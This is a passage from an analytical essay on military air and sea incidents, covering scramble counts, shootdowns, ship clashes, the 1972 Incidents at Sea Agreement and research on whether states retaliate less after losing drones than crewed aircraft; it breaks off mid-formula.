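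Few of these flights violate anyone's territory. A government wants aircraft to identify themselves in its air defence identification zone, which usually extends well beyond its sovereign airspace. Japan scrambled fighters against Chinese aircraft 366 times in the year to March 2026. The single Chinese intrusion into Japanese airspace mentioned in Japan's annual report was by a coast guard helicopter near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Lin and colleagues count this as the fourth Chinese entry since 1945.

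Scrambles over the Baltic mostly concern air traffic rules. During one week in September 2026, NATO jets took off six times to identify Russian aircraft that had violated flight rules (Daily Baltic, *NATO jets scrambled six times to identify Russian aircraft*, 2026). Most had no flight plan and had switched off their transponders, the devices that tell air traffic controllers who and where an aircraft is. One was a reconnaissance plane whose crew stayed in radio contact with controllers, and another was a Tu-134, a passenger model. In a similar week in October 2025, Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence (2025) logged a scramble in which the pilots found nothing. NATO fighters also help civilian aircraft that have lost contact with controllers.

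Taiwan and Japan also count in different units. Taiwan counted the 32 Chinese aircraft it detected on 31 October 2026 as 32 flights, whereas Japan might record a whole formation as one scramble. Changes over time can also be misleading. Chinese flights around Taiwan in the first ten months of 2026 were about half the number for the same months of 2025, but in October the number of Chinese government ships near the island was the highest of the year. Some of the variation is due to weather. Taiwan detected no Chinese aircraft for four days that October, when a typhoon approached.

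An annual count of scrambles also gives a dangerous encounter the same weight as a scramble against a patrol plane on a routine flight. In December 2025, Chinese carrier-based fighters intermittently pointed their radars at Japanese F-15s that had come to watch them. Pilots take this seriously because a fighter can use its radar to aim a missile.

Each intercept gives two pilots a chance to collide, as they did near Hainan, or to misjudge each other. If that chance stays the same, twice as many intercepts should produce about twice as many accidents. Scrambles along NATO's eastern flank rose by more than 250 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO fighter jet scrambles increase 250% as Russia tests border* (2026). The chance of an accident per intercept may also change. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s planes probed NATO’s eastern flank* (2026) reports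 that NATO gave its pilots authority that summer to destroy objects that pose a threat. Since 2004, they had mainly identified and escorted intruders.

### The rate of retaliation and the rate of war

Japan's yearly totals since 1958 add up to 33,565 scrambles, none of which led to war. An escalation rate based on scrambles would be misleadingly low, because a scramble carries almost no risk to begin with. Incidents in which an aircraft was lost are a better starting point.

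The United States lost sixteen aircraft in Peterson's thirteen cases and the Cuban U-2, EC-121 and EP-3 incidents, and it did not strike back after any of them. The NSA's wider count gives a sample of about forty for estimating the rate of war. The true rates of retaliation and war are unlikely to be exactly zero, especially given the discussions of 1962 and 1969. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate such rates, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so for retaliation it gives (0 + 1) ÷ (16 + 2), or 5.6 percent. The last column uses the method behind the rule of three.

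| Outcome | Losses | Times it happened | Rule of succession | Highest rate the losses can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strike in return | 16 | 0 | 5.6% | 17% |
| War | About 40 | 0 | 2.4% | 7% |

The estimate for war is probably too high, because the rule gives war and peace equal weight before any cases are counted. Even so, forty losses without a war are weak evidence that shootdowns are less likely to lead to war than other military disputes. If each loss had carried the 5.4 percent risk of war found for disputes in general, the chance of no war in forty cases would still have been 11 percent.

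The uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Fourteen of the sixteen losses involved the same two nuclear-armed governments, and each had learned from earlier cases what the other would tolerate. Other pairs of states may behave differently. After Turkey shot down its jet, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg notes. Counting that as retaliation and adding it to the sixteen gives a rate of one in 17, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 29 percent. Those 17 cases aren't a fair sample either, since the Turkish case is well known partly because of what Russia did next.

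The sixteen losses also provide little evidence about what happens once two states are already fighting. Nobody died when the Apache was lost near Oman in June 2026, but the United States still launched strikes in response.

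## What has followed clashes between ships?

The number of deaths in a clash between ships has been a poor predictor of what follows. Neither of the two deadliest incidents in the table led to a military reprisal. Both American reprisals came after incidents in which no American had died.

| Incident | Killed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese boats attack USS *Maddox*, 2 August 1964 | 4 North Vietnamese | A warning; the patrol resumes |
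| False report of a second attack, 4 August 1964 | None | US air strikes on North Vietnam |
| North Korea seizes USS *Pueblo*, January 1968 | 1 American | A show of force, then 11 months of talks |
| Iraqi jet hits USS *Stark*, May 1987 | 37 Americans | Washington accepts an apology |
| USS *Samuel B. Roberts* strikes an Iranian mine, April 1988 | None | US attack on Iranian oil platforms and warships |
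| Torpedo sinks South Korea's *Cheonan*, March 2010 | 46 South Koreans | Trade cuts and a complaint to the UN |
| Chinese coast guards board Philippine navy boats, June 2024 | None | Protests, then a local arrangement |

These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't give an escalation rate. They are more useful for showing what made governments strike or hold back.

### Why ships clash so often

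A state cannot hold a stretch of open sea the way an army holds a border. Bowers (2018) points out in *Escalation at Sea* that a state claiming disputed water has to keep sending ships there, because a rival can enter as soon as they leave. Warships may also lawfully sail close to a rival's fleet or through the rival's territorial waters. Ships can shadow each other for days, whereas an air intercept is usually over in minutes. Captains therefore have more time than pilots to ask for orders, but also more chances to collide.

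Many of the ships are coast guard vessels, fishery patrols or fishing boats under official direction rather than warships, and the governments that send them call what they do law enforcement. Their crews can block, ram or fire water cannon, which gives them several options between protesting and shooting. Pilots have no real equivalent, since one aircraft can hardly ram another without destroying both.

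Bowers argues that conditions at sea make clashes frequent and escalation rare. A fight at sea seldom threatens a state's survival or its people on land, reinforcements are often far away, and a ship can withdraw without giving up territory. South Korea's defence ministry counted 510 North Korean provocations at sea between 1954 and 2010, of which 490 were crossings into its waters and 20 were naval engagements. Three of the best-known battles lasted about 14, 30 and 8 minutes.

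None of the 20 engagements led to war, but with so few cases, the risk could still be as high as 14 percent per engagement, according to the method behind the rule of three. Bowers also finds no war among the maritime disputes he drew from the Correlates of War narratives, but his study of disputed boundaries covers the years since the Cold War, when wars between states were rare anyway.

### A false report in the Gulf of Tonkin

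Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats did attack the *Maddox*, a destroyer on an intelligence patrol, on 2 August 1964, and hit it with one bullet, according to *Gulf of Tonkin incident*, an archived encyclopedia article. President Johnson did not retaliate. He warned North Vietnam of "grave consequences" if it attacked again, sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, and ordered both to destroy any attacker (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf*). Patrol boats from Da Nang, in South Vietnam, raided the North Vietnamese coast again on the night of 3 August, so North Vietnam had reason to connect the destroyers with the raids.

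On the night of 4 August the destroyers reported a second attack and fired at radar contacts in the dark. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later concluded that there had been no attack. *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the NSA's reply to his study, accepts that he strengthened the case for this view, which many historians already held. According to HistoryNet, American analysts had mistranslated and misread North Vietnamese messages and convinced the task force that an attack was coming. The crew of the *Maddox* then took ambiguous radar contacts as confirmation.

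The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled his doubts within hours and advised a full review before any further action. Johnson ordered air strikes that night. Three days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* says the resolution gave Johnson "carte blanche" for intervention in Southeast Asia.

The false report of a second attack mattered more than the real first attack because Johnson had issued a public warning in between. He could treat the first attack as a local commander's mistake, but after the warning a second one looked like a deliberate challenge, and ignoring it would have made the warning worthless. Hanyok also found that intelligence officials had presented the intercepts in a way that kept decision-makers from getting a full account of what happened.

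The false report of an attack on 4 August determined when Johnson got authority to use force in Vietnam, and it probably helped him get it almost unopposed. It didn't cause the war by itself, since his officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier and another incident might have served as well. The report could also mislead anyone calculating an escalation rate. No attack took place on 4 August, so a careful researcher would record only the American strikes and might link them to the attack on 2 August, for which Johnson had decided not to retaliate.

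### Hostages, apologies and missing evidence

After North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship, and its 82 surviving crew, President Johnson sent ships and aircraft to the region but chose to negotiate. Bowers recounts that Johnson's adviser Clark Clifford said a spy ship was not worth a war. As in the EC-121 case a year later, the war in Vietnam was a reason not to start another one. Bombing North Korea could also have killed the prisoners without recovering them. North Korea released the crew after an American general signed an apology that he had publicly disowned beforehand. Holding the crew gave North Korea leverage that discouraged a strike, but it also prolonged the crisis. A country that captured a drone would not have that leverage.

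The US frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War when an Iraqi pilot fired two missiles at it. Iraq said he had mistaken the ship for an Iranian target, apologised and later paid compensation. The United States was leaning towards Iraq in the war and so had little wish to punish it. President Reagan instead blamed Iran for the danger in the Gulf and went ahead with a plan to escort Kuwaiti tankers. The escorts increased friction with Iran, although Iran had not attacked the *Stark*.

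On that mission, the *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine in April 1988, injuring ten sailors. Divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian minelayer that US forces had captured the year before. Four days after the explosion, the US Navy warned the men aboard two Iranian oil platforms to leave, then attacked the platforms. Iranian ships and boats came out to fight. American forces sank a frigate and a missile boat and crippled a second frigate, killing more than 50 Iranians by common estimates. Two American airmen died in a helicopter crash.

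The Iranian counterattack turned a limited reprisal into a day-long battle. American commanders then stopped it from growing further by letting Iran tow the crippled frigate away. The fighting did not become a general war, but it left American captains expecting another attack, and less than three months later the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

South Korea had no comparable evidence in the first weeks after the *Cheonan* sank. Nobody had seen a submarine, and an international team took almost two months to attribute the sinking to a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied responsibility. Bowers argues that the delay in attribution made an immediate reprisal hard to justify and gave Washington and Beijing time to calm the situation.

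Bowers counts the sinking as a case without escalation. But that November, North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing four people, and South Korea returned fire with artillery. Bowers's classification holds only if the two attacks were unconnected.

### Ramming without shooting

China and the Philippines have clashed repeatedly over reefs and shoals in the South China Sea. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called the action deliberate but not an armed attack. Calling it an armed attack would have raised the question of whether the United States had to help the Philippines under their defence treaty. A month later the Chinese and Philippine governments agreed on a provisional arrangement for supplying the Philippine outpost there.

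The worst collision happened in August 2025, when a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. China disclosed no casualties at the time. Because both ships in the collision were Chinese, neither China nor the Philippines had a foreign attack to retaliate for.

The clashes continued in 2026:

- In June, the two navies had what Zheng (2026), in *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*, describes as a rare confrontation of their own.
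- In July, men on a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy came to blows (Dang (2026), in *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal*).
- Days later, a Chinese ship fired water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel (The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026)), and the next day Chinese ships did so again, in the week's third confrontation (Watson, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew*).
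- In September, a Chinese coast guard ship rammed another fisheries vessel, damaging its railings and deck but injuring nobody (AsiaOne's *China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission* (2026)).

Marcos said in May 2024 that if a deliberate act killed a Filipino, it would come very close to an act of war. This gives China a reason to avoid gunfire, but crews can't fully control the effects of a ramming. If each clash had a 1 percent chance of killing someone (an invented figure), the chance of at least one death in 50 clashes would be 39 percent. Marcos would find it harder to back down after a death because he named that threshold in public, though the *Stark* and *Cheonan* cases show that war would not be inevitable.

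### The 1972 agreement

American and Soviet crews played similar games in the 1960s. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement four years later. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out its main rules:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and don't disrupt the other side's formations.
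- A ship watching another keeps a safe distance and doesn't hinder it.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines lights on its bridge.
- Ships use agreed signals, and pilots take care near ships that are launching or landing aircraft.
- Each side gives notice of dangerous activities on the high seas.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. At American insistence, the agreement set no rules for encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. Naval officers from the two sides also met every year to review recent incidents.

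Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He takes the figures from a retired admiral's article rather than from a navy count. Bowers gives a total of 422 dangerous acts from 1950 to 1984, or about 12 a year. The two sets of figures can't describe the same thing, because 40 a year from 1974 to 1984 would make 440, more than Bowers's total for the whole period. The direction of the change is better supported, as Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, also reports a substantial fall over the first decade.

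Chance alone wouldn't explain a drop from 100 to 40. If incidents were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(100 + 40), or about 12, and the drop of 60 is about five times that. But other things changed in the same years. Winkler blames the earlier incidents partly on the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together (U.S. Naval Institute), and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving. Incidents can also fall without any agreement. Those involving aircraft fell sharply once satellites took over much of the reconnaissance (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018).

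Two episodes are better evidence for the agreement than the yearly totals. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1983, Soviet ships harassed the search for the wreckage of Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The United States protested through the channel set up by the agreement, and the American fleet commander said the harassment then stopped.

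The agreement probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much. There is no evidence that it lowered the chance of war per incident, since none of the earlier incidents had led to war either. It also did not end dangerous flying. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly buzzed the destroyer *Donald Cook*, once at an estimated distance of 30 feet (Stars and Stripes (2016)).

China and the United States signed a looser agreement in 1998. It copied the yearly meetings but left out the special signals that American and Soviet ships had used (U.S. Naval Institute). In 2014 the two governments added rules for encounters, but these are voluntary, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the understandings ambiguous. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed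 only in 2024, so the two sides lost this channel when relations worsened and they needed it most.

Pedrozo opposes a full copy of the 1972 agreement, partly because it would bind only the two armed forces, but most of the Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the towed cable of the surveillance ship *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path. Rules that require crews to exchange signals would also have to change to cover vessels without crews.

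### Vessels with nobody aboard

In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the survey ship *Bowditch* was preparing to recover it. The *Bowditch*'s crew asked for it back by radio, the Pentagon protested, and China returned the drone five days later.

Iran took American surface drones at least twice in 2022. One of its ships attached a tow line to a Saildrone, a small surveillance craft, and released it under pressure from US Navy forces. Days later an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. Neither side fired in these incidents.

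Events in September 2026 were more violent, but by then the United States and Iran were at war. US sea drones had struck an Iranian submarine and ship maintenance facility that July (Barrett 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*), so Iran could no longer assume that an American drone boat carried only sensors. On 8 September Iran announced that it had captured an underwater drone. US Central Command played down the loss, describing the drone as an older model that had malfunctioned.

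A week later the command announced that it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats and several missing fishermen (Toropin (2026), in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*). If both accounts concern the same boats, US forces may have killed several people while defending a vessel with nobody aboard. A dataset that records only the losses of the side defending its vessel, here the United States, would show no deaths.

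According to Central Command, US aircraft also destroyed two Iranian sea drones, on 29 November and 3 December, as they tried to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*). These strikes provide little evidence about the effect of having no crew, because American forces had also attacked crewed Iranian minelayers.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish whether a drone has been lost. In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit a Saildrone (Xinhua, *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait*, 2026), but a US official replied that every Saildrone was accounted for and working (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026). On 5 December the Guards announced the capture of another American drone boat, which they identified as a Corsair worth more than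 $1.5 million (Press TV, *‘Intelligence superiority’*, 2026). A government can deny or invent the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed ship, because no crew goes missing.

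## Do states respond more mildly when the aircraft they lose has no crew?

In experiments, American officers respond more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Governments may do the same, but we can't confirm this from the historical record because they seldom bomb anyone after losing either kind of aircraft. In May 2026, however, the United States bombed Iran after losing a drone.

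### Why a lost drone might matter less

Lin-Greenberg bases his theory of remote-controlled restraint on two motives for retaliation, calculation and anger. A calculating government retaliates to prevent further attacks, either by destroying the weapons the attacker would use again or by showing that attacks will bring harm in return. If it matches its response to the harm it suffered, the loss of a machine calls for only a mild response. An angry government wants to punish the attacker and accepts more risk to do so. A lost drone should provoke less anger because nobody has died.

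The two motives lead to different predictions as losses mount. A state acting on calculation may eventually fight to protect drones it depends on, while a state acting on anger should respond mildly however many it loses, as long as nobody dies.

Secrecy may also make responses milder, because a government can deny that a wrecked drone was its own, while a dead or captured pilot makes denial difficult. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation (2019), reports that during the Cold War Washington generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost, even when the other side displayed the wreckage. He contrasts this with more forceful responses to crewed losses, though most of these were only strongly worded protests. The United States lost at least sixteen crewed reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 2001 without striking back, so in those cases using drones instead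 could only have reduced the protests.

### Seven wargames

*Game of Drones* (2019) describes wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 to test the theory. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

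In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional US ally, has a border dispute with Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts and warned that it would use force if Katunia attacked again. A third sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level of US forces and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth staged a show of force.

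All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes. Two chose military facilities as targets, and the third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the fighting. One, for example, picked a single missile site and planned to hit it from friendly airspace.

Lin-Greenberg also recorded which concerns came up as the teams talked:

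| Concern | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Causing unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

These discussions are better evidence of calculation than of anger, since one crewed-aircraft team planned a strike without expressing a wish to punish anyone. Drone teams worried about looking weak more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and they responded by posturing. As one player put it, "Don't destroy the SAM [surface-to-air missile], but signal that we can."

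If the type of aircraft made no difference, chance alone would split the teams this cleanly once in 35 times, or 2.9 percent of the time. In that case, three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost. There are 7! ÷ (3! × 4!) = 35 ways to choose which three teams lose the crewed aircraft, and only one of them picks exactly those three.

This is fairly good evidence that the difference between the two scenarios mattered, but weak evidence of how much. By the method behind the rule of three, the true strike rate could still be as high as 53 percent after the loss of a drone, given no strikes in four games, and as low as 37 percent after the loss of a crewed aircraft, given three strikes in three games.

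The teams that lost a crewed aircraft had also lost four people and had bodies to recover from hostile territory, so the games can't show what those teams would have done if the crew had survived.

A more serious limitation is that the games had only one side. Katunia never reacted, so the games measured the players' first response rather than escalation. They could not show whether a strike would have led to a larger fight or whether a mild response would have invited another attack. The players were also American military personnel who knew that nobody would really die, and elected leaders may give more weight to public opinion.

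### When the pilot survives

In a survey experiment by Lin-Greenberg, 158 US military officers chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Each officer read about a shootdown and chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The aircraft was either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been taken prisoner or come home safely.

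His dissertation breaks down the answers from two samples, one of 78 officers and one of 1,609 members of the American public. The table combines the public's answers about strong and weak opponents. "Any military response" means an airstrike or a show of force.

| What happened | Officers: airstrike | Officers: any military response | Public: airstrike | Public: any military response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
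| Pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone lost | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

Among officers, support for an airstrike depended mostly on whether the pilot died. Six of 19 wanted one after the pilot was rescued and four of 19 after the loss of a drone, a difference that could easily be chance. The public sample is large enough to show a real gap, with about twice as many people choosing an airstrike after a rescue as after the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people may think the pilot survived by luck.

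More than a third of the officers still wanted a military response to the loss of a drone. One Air Force lieutenant colonel wrote that the type of aircraft "should be immaterial to the policy response".

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) reports an experiment by other researchers that had a similar result in the United States but not in India. Participants said whether, after losing an aircraft over disputed territory, their country should shoot down the next military plane the rival sent there. Among 259 Americans, 64 percent approved if the lost aircraft had a crew and 23 percent if it was a drone. A group of 656 people who knew more about military affairs, most of them American, answered similarly.

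Among 263 Indians, the difference was not statistically significant. With about 130 people in each condition, the test would probably have detected a gap of 17 percentage points or more, so a gap as wide as the American one (41 points) is very unlikely. The Indian respondents were also much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that they may be more used to border clashes. If that is the reason, the restraining effect of having no crew aboard could be weakest between neighbours who fight often. But the Indian and American public samples both came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and neither was representative of its country.

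CNAS also found that people with military service were more willing than others to escalate over a lost drone, but no more willing over a crewed aircraft. Military advisers may therefore see less difference between the two losses than the public does.

### Real losses in pairs

The most useful real cases are pairs in which a state lost both a drone and a crewed aircraft to the same opponent.

| Owner and opponent | Response to the drone loss | Response to the crewed loss | What else differed |
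|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Turkey, October and November 2015 | Denied losing an aircraft | Bombed Turkish-backed rebels; imposed sanctions | The pilot died, and it was the second shootdown in six weeks |
| India and Pakistan, 2015 and 2019 | No escalation | Reportedly threatened missile strikes | Pakistan held the pilot, and India had just bombed Pakistan |
| United States and Iran, May and June 2026 | Air strikes | Air strikes | Iran may have hit the helicopter by accident |

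Turkey's shootdowns of a drone and a Russian jet fit the theory best. After losing the jet, Russia bombed rebels in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey and cancelled a visit there by its foreign minister. But rebels on the ground had shot the pilot as he parachuted down, so the bombing may have been meant for his killers as much as for Turkey. Russia had already been bombing rebels in Syria, and it did not attack Turkey's own forces after either shootdown. Russia also denied owning the drone, so it could hardly have retaliated for its loss.

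The two Indian cases make a weaker comparison. The 2019 crisis began when militants based in Pakistan attacked Indian troops and India responded by bombing a suspected training camp. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, but Pakistan released the pilot before India launched any. Prime Minister Narendra Modi was running for re-election and had promised to be tough on terrorism. The pilot's capture added to the pressure on him, but losing a drone during the same crisis might also have been dangerous.

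The two American cases count against the theory that states respond more mildly when the aircraft they lose has no crew. At the end of May 2026, Iran shot down an MQ-1, a drone of the same family as the one in the wargames. Gambrell (2026) reports in *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* that US aircraft struck Iranian air defences, a drone control station and two attack drones. Iran then fired two ballistic missiles towards bases in Kuwait that housed American troops, and US forces shot both down.

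The Apache went down nine days after those strikes began. The United States then struck nearly 20 targets, and Iran said it had fired missiles at an air base in Jordan and drones at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, according to The Aviationist (2026). President Trump said both pilots were uninjured but that the United States "must, of necessity, respond to this attack" (CBS News' *U.S. Apache helicopter shot down by Iran, Trump says*).

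The United States hit similar kinds of target after both losses. It may have hit more after losing the Apache, but officials gave no total for the earlier strikes. US Central Command also gave reasons other than the lost aircraft for both rounds of strikes. It said the attack drones it destroyed in May had threatened ships (Seapower's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026)), and in June it cited recent attacks on US forces and commercial shipping as well as the loss of the helicopter (CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026)).

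A player in one of the 2017 wargames said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In 2026 the war had already begun, so bombing a few more radars did not require a decision to go to war. The two American cases therefore show that a state may strike over a lost drone during a shaky ceasefire, but not that it would do so in peacetime.

An Israeli case adds to the evidence that a state can respond strongly to losing a crewed aircraft even when the crew survives. Alnajar notes in a review of Lin-Greenberg's later book that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in February 2018 after losing an F-16 whose pilot lived. But Israeli jets were already raiding targets in Syria when the F-16 was hit, so this was not an isolated shootdown either.

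### Other drone losses

Iran's shootdown of the Global Hawk in June 2019 is the only one of these cases in which a leader publicly explained what the lack of a crew meant to him. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The drone cost about $130 million, but he did not treat the price as a reason to strike, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

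Trump ordered air strikes after losing a drone, then changed his mind, whereas Kennedy in 1962 and Nixon in 1969 only considered bombing after losing crewed aircraft. By that measure, the drone loss came closer to a strike than either crewed loss.

In March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the Pentagon, one of them then struck the drone's propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States protested and released video of the encounter but did not use force.

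The closest crewed equivalent is the collision near Hainan in 2001, which didn't lead to a strike either. But the Hainan crisis lasted much longer because China held the American crew and had lost a pilot of its own. Nobody died or was captured in the Black Sea incident. An uncrewed aircraft may therefore make a crisis shorter and easier to settle, even when neither side would have gone to war over a crewed one. But the two cases also involved different opponents, and by 2023 the United States was arming Ukraine while trying to avoid fighting Russia directly.

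Some drone losses barely caused a crisis. Syria shot down an American drone in 2015, and the incident did not escalate. Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in June 2017, and Iran's government made no public comment. A month earlier, Iranian officials had threatened to strike Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked Iranian security forces.

These four cases and the Russian and Indian drones of 2015 make six drone losses outside a war between the two states involved. None led to a strike in return, but six cases are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 39 percent. None of the sixteen American losses of crewed aircraft led to a strike either.

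Drone losses could look safer than they are if governments send drones on missions where little is at stake. Lin-Greenberg counters that China flies drones over contested waters and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic region. His examples show that some drone missions are sensitive, but not that drones and crewed aircraft fly equally sensitive missions on average.

The largest counts of lost drones come from wars and are the hardest to interpret. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down about 20 MQ-9 drones in 2024 and 2025, according to Antiwar.com's summary of a *Bloomberg* report. American forces were bombing the Houthis for much of that time over attacks on shipping, so nobody can tell which strikes, if any, were a response to a lost drone.

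By August 2026 the United States had lost 45 MQ-9s in the war with Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft. An American official said that some had crashed after their communications link failed, rather than being shot down (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Dividing the known American reprisals by 45 would therefore not give a rate of retaliation for shootdowns either.

### Where restraint may run out

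Lin-Greenberg expects a state to respond more forcefully once repeated attacks reduce its ability to operate, and he expects states with small fleets to reach that point sooner. The 45 lost MQ-9s were about a quarter of the American fleet, and Defence Industry Europe reported that the fleet had fallen below its operational minimum. After losing the MQ-1, the US struck Iranian air defences, as his theory would predict for a state protecting its remaining drones, but it was also attacking such targets for other reasons.

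In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into broader conflicts. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg's evidence concerns one incident at a time and that his systematic case studies end in May 2022. If restraint also makes states more willing to launch drones and to shoot at them, many mild responses could still add up to a lot of violence.

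The Predator in the wargames was an ageing aircraft worth about $4 million, and one player joked about sending Katunia the bill. An MQ-9 costs $30 million to $50 million. Trump's decision in 2019 suggests that price alone may not matter much. Secret equipment might, however. An officer on one drone team said that after losing an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send special forces or bomb the wreckage. Either would mean using force on the opponent's territory, even though nobody had died.

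All the aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's shootdown experiments were on reconnaissance missions. A drone on its way to attack is different because the side that shoots it down may then attack the sites that support it. On 5 June 2026, US forces destroyed four Iranian attack drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then struck radar sites on the coast. Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain within hours of losing the drones, according to CENTCOM (2026). The missiles were more likely a response to the radar strikes than to the loss of the drones, which would have destroyed themselves anyway.

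Removing the crew from an aircraft protects only the operator's own personnel. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

A falling drone can kill people on the ground, most likely in the country that shot it down or in a third state. Remote-controlled restraint is a theory about the drone's owner, so it doesn't cover how those governments would respond. The nearest precedent is a missile that landed in a Polish village in November 2022 and killed two people. Poland did not retaliate, and its leaders soon concluded that the missile had probably come from Ukrainian air defences firing at a Russian attack. Restraint might have been harder if the missile had been Russian.

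All the drones in Lin-Greenberg's experiments were remotely piloted, so we don't know whether his results extend to aircraft that fly themselves. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without human involvement after locking on, and Turkey was developing a jet-powered combat drone that can take off, cruise and land by itself, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

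The basic argument for restraint should still apply to autonomous aircraft, because the owner loses no people. But the owner may know less about what happened. A remote pilot can usually report where an aircraft was and what it was doing when a missile hit it. If an autonomous aircraft disappears while out of contact, its owner may not know whether it had crossed a border or attacked something first. That doubt could give a government a reason to let the matter drop, or it could leave each government convinced that the other had started the fight.

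Uncrewed combat jets may also fly in formation with crewed ones. A pilot who sees a missile hit a nearby drone may assume the next missile will target the crewed jet, and shoot back before the government has decided how to respond to the loss of the drone.

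## Do uncrewed systems make incidents more frequent?

Uncrewed systems probably make incidents more frequent, because leaders send drones where they would not send pilots and opponents shoot at drones more readily. A large enough rise in incidents could also make escalation more frequent, even if each incident is less likely to escalate.

### Number of incidents times risk

The expected number of escalations is

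E = N × p

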